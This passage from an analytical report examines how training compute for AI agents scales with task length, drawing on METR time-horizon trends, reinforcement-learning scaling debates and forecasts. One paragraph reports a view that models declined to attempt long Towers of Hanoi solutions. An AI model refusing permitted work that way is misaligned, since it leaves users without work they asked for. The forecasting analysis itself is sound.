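The table lists the least that each saving requires. The effects on growth come from simplified arguments unless the entry gives a measurement.

| Saving | What it needs | Effect on growth with length |
|---|---|---|
| Lower compute per token in long attempts | Context resets, or cheaper attention | Compute per attempt falls from nearly quadratic to linear |
| Successes frequent enough to learn from | A curriculum | Batch size falls from exponential to linear in *h1* |
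| Fewer training steps | A curriculum | Exponent falls from 1.70 to 1.33 in synthetic logic |
| Fewer wasted turns | A turn limit that follows the agent's ability | Constant factor, 28% of tokens in one test |
| Less training on late parts of recordings | A curriculum with selected long examples | Constant factor, 23% of training time in one test |
| Less noise in the credit for each action | Accurate value estimates | Exponent could fall from 2 to 1 |
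| Practice on a late step without repeating earlier ones | Subtasks with saved starting states and checks | Exponent falls by one if steps need different skills, otherwise little change |
| Lower reliability needed from training | Subtasks that the agent can check and retry at deployment | Training cost per skill stops growing with the length of the whole task |
| Less waiting through parallel work | Subtasks that don't depend on one another | No saving in compute |

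## What would each answer mean for forecasts of agents' task lengths?

A developer who trains one agent on tasks of one length has little reason to care whether a saving comes from a lower exponent or a smaller constant factor. A forecaster does, because the exponent determines how much longer tasks can get for a given increase in compute. If cost is $kL^a$ and task length grows by a factor $g$ each year, training compute has to grow by a factor

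$$c = g^a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = c^{1/a}$$

The table applies this in both directions. The second column assumes task length grows eightfold a year, doubling every four months. The last two columns assume training compute grows fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that compute for the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. The last column starts from an agent that can do 16-hour tasks and ends at 2,000 hours, about one person's working year.

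| Exponent | Compute growth needed for eightfold growth in length | Growth in length from fivefold growth in compute | Time from 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8 | 5.0 | 3.0 years |
| 1.33 | 16 | 3.4 | 4.0 years |
| 2 | 64 | 2.2 | 6.0 years |
| 2.36 | 135 | 2.0 | 7.1 years |

Wang and colleagues measured the exponents 1.33 (with a curriculum) and 2.36 (with training only at the target depth) on logic problems. These exponents describe how the number of training steps grows, so the exponents for compute would probably be higher.

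The table is an illustration that assumes training tokens rise in proportion to the time a human needs for a task and nothing improves except the amount of compute. Both assumptions matter a lot. If tokens rose only with the 0.8 power of human time, as in the earlier example, eightfold yearly growth in task length at an exponent of 2 would take 28 times as much compute each year instead of 64 times.

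If splitting cut training compute by a factor of 20 at every task length but left the exponent unchanged, agents would reach each future task length 1.9 years earlier, the time compute takes to grow 20-fold. Task lengths would still grow at the old rate. Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1 would instead bring longer tasks forward by more, with the 2,000-hour task coming three years earlier and a 20,000-hour task about four and a half.

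### How fast task lengths are growing

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which it predicts that a model will succeed half the time. In January, METR (2026) put the horizon's doubling time at 196 days over the full series since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. The horizon therefore grows 3.6-fold a year at the slower rate and 17-fold at the faster one. With an exponent of 2, training compute would have to grow 13-fold a year to sustain the slower rate and almost 300-fold to sustain the faster one, so the starting date matters as much as the exponent.

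Later estimates fall between the two. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot.

The newest data points are the least certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few tasks that long, and for many of them it has only guesses of how long a human would take. Since May, METR has warned on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented a further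 round of tests for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America, this round includes much longer and more open-ended tasks.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, offers a rough cross-check. The score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian news site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon would grow about sevenfold a year. The check isn't independent, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

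Equal multiples of human time may not be equally hard for a model either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The task lengths models can handle could therefore grow quickly within the 2-to-30-minute range without any change in how training cost grows. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, so the effect explains less of the recent growth in task lengths.

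In data from real work, the growth rate depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A METR-style curve through each month's two success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, or roughly fivefold growth a year. The same curves give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, or only 1.6-fold growth a year, because success improved proportionally more on the longer tasks.

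Two data points are very little to fit a curve to, and OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. But Naam reaches similar conclusions from the more detailed data. He puts the 80% horizon for real work at 16 minutes at OpenAI after adjustment and about 9 minutes at Google, and finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. With an exponent of 2, compute must grow about 27-fold a year if task length grows fivefold a year, but 2.5-fold if task length grows 1.6-fold. A forecaster therefore has to choose how reliable the agent must be before asking whether compute can keep up.

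METR's definition of a task also limits what we can learn about splitting from its trend. METR wants each task to be a coherent unit that nobody could "trivially split into independent pieces", so it would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The easiest tasks to split therefore don't lengthen METR's horizons. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. If splitting does help with METR's long tasks, it must work on parts that depend on one another, which require the most coordination and correction.

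### Why fast growth doesn't show that splitting works

If compute grows fivefold a year, task length can grow eightfold only if other improvements make up the difference. Those improvements must contribute a factor of 1.6 a year if the exponent is 1, 3.2 if it is 1.33, 12.8 if it is 2, and 27 if it is 2.36. The trend in task length is consistent with all four exponents, so a forecaster can't tell from fast growth alone whether the exponent is low, perhaps because of splitting, or high but offset by other improvements.

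One of several candidates for those other improvements is that developers have moved a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning. If that share rises from 1% to 50% over two years while total compute grows fivefold each year, compute for reinforcement learning grows 1,250-fold, or about 35-fold a year. Even at an exponent of 2, task length could then grow almost sixfold a year without any splitting. Once the share stops rising, growth in task length falls back to 2.2-fold a year.

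Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, written in November 2025, argues that developers were close to that point. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. Giving the model 100 times as much compute per answer raised its score on a maths competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. Comparisons of later models fit this pattern. OpenAI's o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and matched its scores with about a third as many tokens.

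Such poor returns were still worthwhile as long as reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training compute. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pre-training. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by almost ten. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had already reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps from ten or a hundred times more reinforcement learning, and then an end to scaling that adds little to total compute.

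His figure of 10,000 describes how scores on a fixed test rise with compute. Task length doesn't vary, so the figure isn't a scaling exponent in the sense used here. It does suggest that one source of fast growth was temporary, which matters for forecasts.

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that Ord's evidence was too limited for firm conclusions. The o1 charts contain few points, and the original version had no numbers on the compute axis. The returns also depend on the training algorithm. In one study of smaller training runs, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If OpenAI could double its slope too, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold. Epoch AI thinks early reasoning models were probably trained inefficiently, because reinforcement learning cost too little for anyone to optimise it much.

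The second part of the reply concerns the cost of running a model. Ord worries that future gains will require ever more tokens per answer, which customers pay for on every use. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. For example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025, but a newer model needed only 5 million that December. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months.

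A similar decline in the compute needed per rollout would also let developers do more training. If it fell fivefold each year while a developer's total compute grew fivefold, the developer could do 25 times as much training as the year before, enough for task length to grow fivefold if the exponent is 2. But Epoch AI's figure partly reflects small models that learn by imitating larger ones. A developer training the most capable model can't save compute that way, so the figure is probably too optimistic for that kind of training.

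Better pre-training can lengthen the tasks an agent can complete, even before any reinforcement learning begins. Under the simple model in which any wrong action ruins the attempt, an agent that gets 99% of actions right completes a 69-action task half the time, and one that gets 99.5% right completes a 138-action task half the time. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon, whatever the exponent for training on long tasks. *Why is AI still scaling?*, a 12 Grams of Carbon blog post that responds to Patel's question about rewards and compute, attributes most of the progress to pre-training. It says the jumps in performance with Claude 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.5 came from new pre-trained models, and that better data and better coding products also helped. The post includes no measurements that separate these causes.

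Goedecke answered the same question by pointing to fixed bugs and traits such as persistence, and he gives an example of each. He recounts a second-hand story that OpenAI's first attempt to train GPT-4 added up many small values in a number format that was too imprecise for the sum. Fixing a mistake like that can save a lot of compute without a new training method. For persistence, he cites a well-known experiment on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. He thinks the models failed the larger versions because they refused to try once it was clear that the solution would take hundreds of moves. A model that has learned to keep going could immediately attempt much longer tasks. The gain would appear on METR's chart as a jump in ability, but nobody could repeat it every year.

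AI models may now be contributing to the efficiency gains. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in autumn 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their main finding, that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic could still have moved existing compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning without changing the total.

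This finding is hard for outsiders to evaluate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. METR added that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. The public evidence doesn't include an estimate of how much splitting contributed.

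Quick feedback on coding tasks is another possible explanation. A compiler reports errors within seconds, and an agent can run a test suite a hundred times before submitting its work. It can therefore find and fix many mistakes that would otherwise ruin the attempt, even if training rewards only the final result. Developers can also use the same tests to reward partial progress. None of this requires an orchestrator or a fresh context. Much of METR's suite consists of software tasks with clear success criteria, so fast growth there may depend on checks that other kinds of work don't have.

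### Task length as a multiplier on compute

Forecasters once treated the cost of long tasks explicitly. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report that estimated how much compute it would take to train AI capable of transforming the economy. Part of her estimate multiplied three quantities:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{compute per second of work} \times \text{number of samples} \times \text{effective horizon length}$$

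The effective horizon length is how long a model has to work before developers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, it is about a second. For transformative AI, Cotra considered short horizons of one second to about 17 minutes, medium horizons of up to about 12 days, and long horizons of up to about 32 years. Because horizon length multiplies the compute required, the model with the longest horizon needs a billion times as much compute as the one with the shortest.

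In this report's terms, her model has an exponent of 1. Each sample takes more compute as tasks lengthen, but the number of samples depends only on the size of the neural network. The rough argument for whole-task training gives an exponent of 2 because both quantities grow with task length.

Her effective horizon can also be much shorter than the task. If a check after ten minutes reliably shows whether a subtask went well, a year-long project made of such subtasks has an effective horizon of about ten minutes. If the important faults appear only when someone assembles the whole project, the effective horizon may be close to a year. Counting a year as 2,000 working hours, the second project would need about 12,000 times as much training compute as the first. Which of her multipliers applies therefore depends on whether splitting works.

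More recent forecasts tend to extrapolate the measured horizons directly. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range from 15 to 40 hours. She started from the long-run doubling rate and raised her estimate slightly because growth had recently looked faster. By early March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought this forecast was much too conservative.

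This approach has no separate term for the cost of training on longer tasks. The trend already includes the effect of whatever has offset that cost so far, and the forecaster assumes that this effect will continue. Leaving out the term hasn't made Cotra's forecast too high so far, since growth in early 2026 was faster than even her raised estimate implied. But the method projects one-off gains, such as those from a rising share of compute for reinforcement learning, as if they would recur.

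Forecasters have shortened their timelines further since then. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, as now expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 after all. It names METR's report on Anthropic as the most influential new evidence. Naam, however, calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks at OpenAI and Google more than a hundredfold. Part of that gap was expected, because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster.

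### The risk of extrapolating one exponent

Even a well-measured exponent might not hold for much longer tasks. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, tested how well such extrapolations work in two video games, the space shooter Starpilot and the survival game Craftax. They trained small neural networks using between $10^{15}$ and $10^{17}$ FLOPs, fitted a line through the results, and predicted performance with more compute. They measured performance with Elo, a rating system from chess, by having pairs of agents play the same levels and counting the higher score on each level as a win.

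At ten times the largest fitted budget, the predicted win rates were off by about 6 percentage points, too high in one game and too low in the other. At a hundred times the budget, both predictions were too high, by about 80 Elo points or 11 percentage points. The fitted lines rise by 241 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, so the largest run in each game did only as well as the line predicted for a run with a little under half its compute. The predictions were still accurate for such a long extrapolation, and the authors used them to set a new record on Craftax. The predictions were much worse when they fitted the average game score instead of Elo.

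Zheng and colleagues also found that the trend reversed for a stretch in Craftax, where a larger model beat a smaller one at $10^{14}$ FLOPs, lost to it at $3\times10^{14}$, and won again at $10^{15}$. The likely cause is that the agents first learned to fight enemies, then learned to enter a dungeon and stopped fighting. The new skill replaced the old one, so it didn't require a larger model. Zheng and colleagues conclude that there may be no single scaling law that applies to every environment.

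Neither game involved a language model, and the experiments varied the training budget while the games stayed the same. They provide no exponent for task length, but the skills agents need could easily change in a similar way as tasks get longer. A ten-hour coding task might mostly require careful editing, while a thousand-hour project might depend on planning, documentation and design. An exponent measured on the first kind of task wouldn't include the cost of learning the skills needed for the second.

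Small errors in the exponent also produce larger forecast errors over longer ranges. Going from 16-hour to 2,000-hour tasks is a 125-fold increase. If a developer measured an exponent of 2 and the real one was 2.36, the longer tasks would need 5.7 times as much compute as predicted. With compute growing fivefold a year, agents would reach 2,000-hour tasks about a year later than predicted. If the exponent changed partway, the error could be much larger.

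### Which kinds of work would slow first

Suppose coordination and whole-task correction use up whatever the subtasks save, so the exponent stays near 2. Growth in task length would then slow as the one-off gains ran out, much sooner for some kinds of work than for others.

Progress would probably slow first on work with delayed or unclear results. If a sales strategy takes three months to show results, a developer who trains on real outcomes can complete only four successive rounds of updates a year, no matter how many copies of the agent run in parallel. The developer also can't save the state of a market and try the second month again. Newsroom America, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, gives choosing a new research direction as another case where reinforcement learning is hard to apply. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's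 staff judged useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses may have other causes, such as a lack of good training examples, but they appear in the kinds of work where training on long tasks would cost the most.

Large designs with many interdependent parts would come next. Changing the architecture of a big program can create conflicts between parts that pass all their own tests, and some of these conflicts appear only under real use. Success rates already vary widely across OpenAI's technical work. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that run its models. These categories differ in difficulty as well as in how easily they divide into subtasks, so the figures don't isolate the effect of interdependence.

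Growth in agents' task lengths would continue longest in translating a program file by file, rebuilding a program against an existing test suite, and proving theorems in a language that a computer can check. In each case, a program can check intermediate results, and a developer can save the state and try again.

If splitting lowers the exponent, it would most likely do so in this last group, and forecasts for different kinds of work would diverge. With compute growing fivefold a year, tasks would become 125 times longer in three years at an exponent of 1 and 11 times longer at an exponent of 2. Two fields that started with the same horizon would then differ by a factor of 11. METR already expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, and a forecast based on coding tasks would become a worse guide to other work each year.
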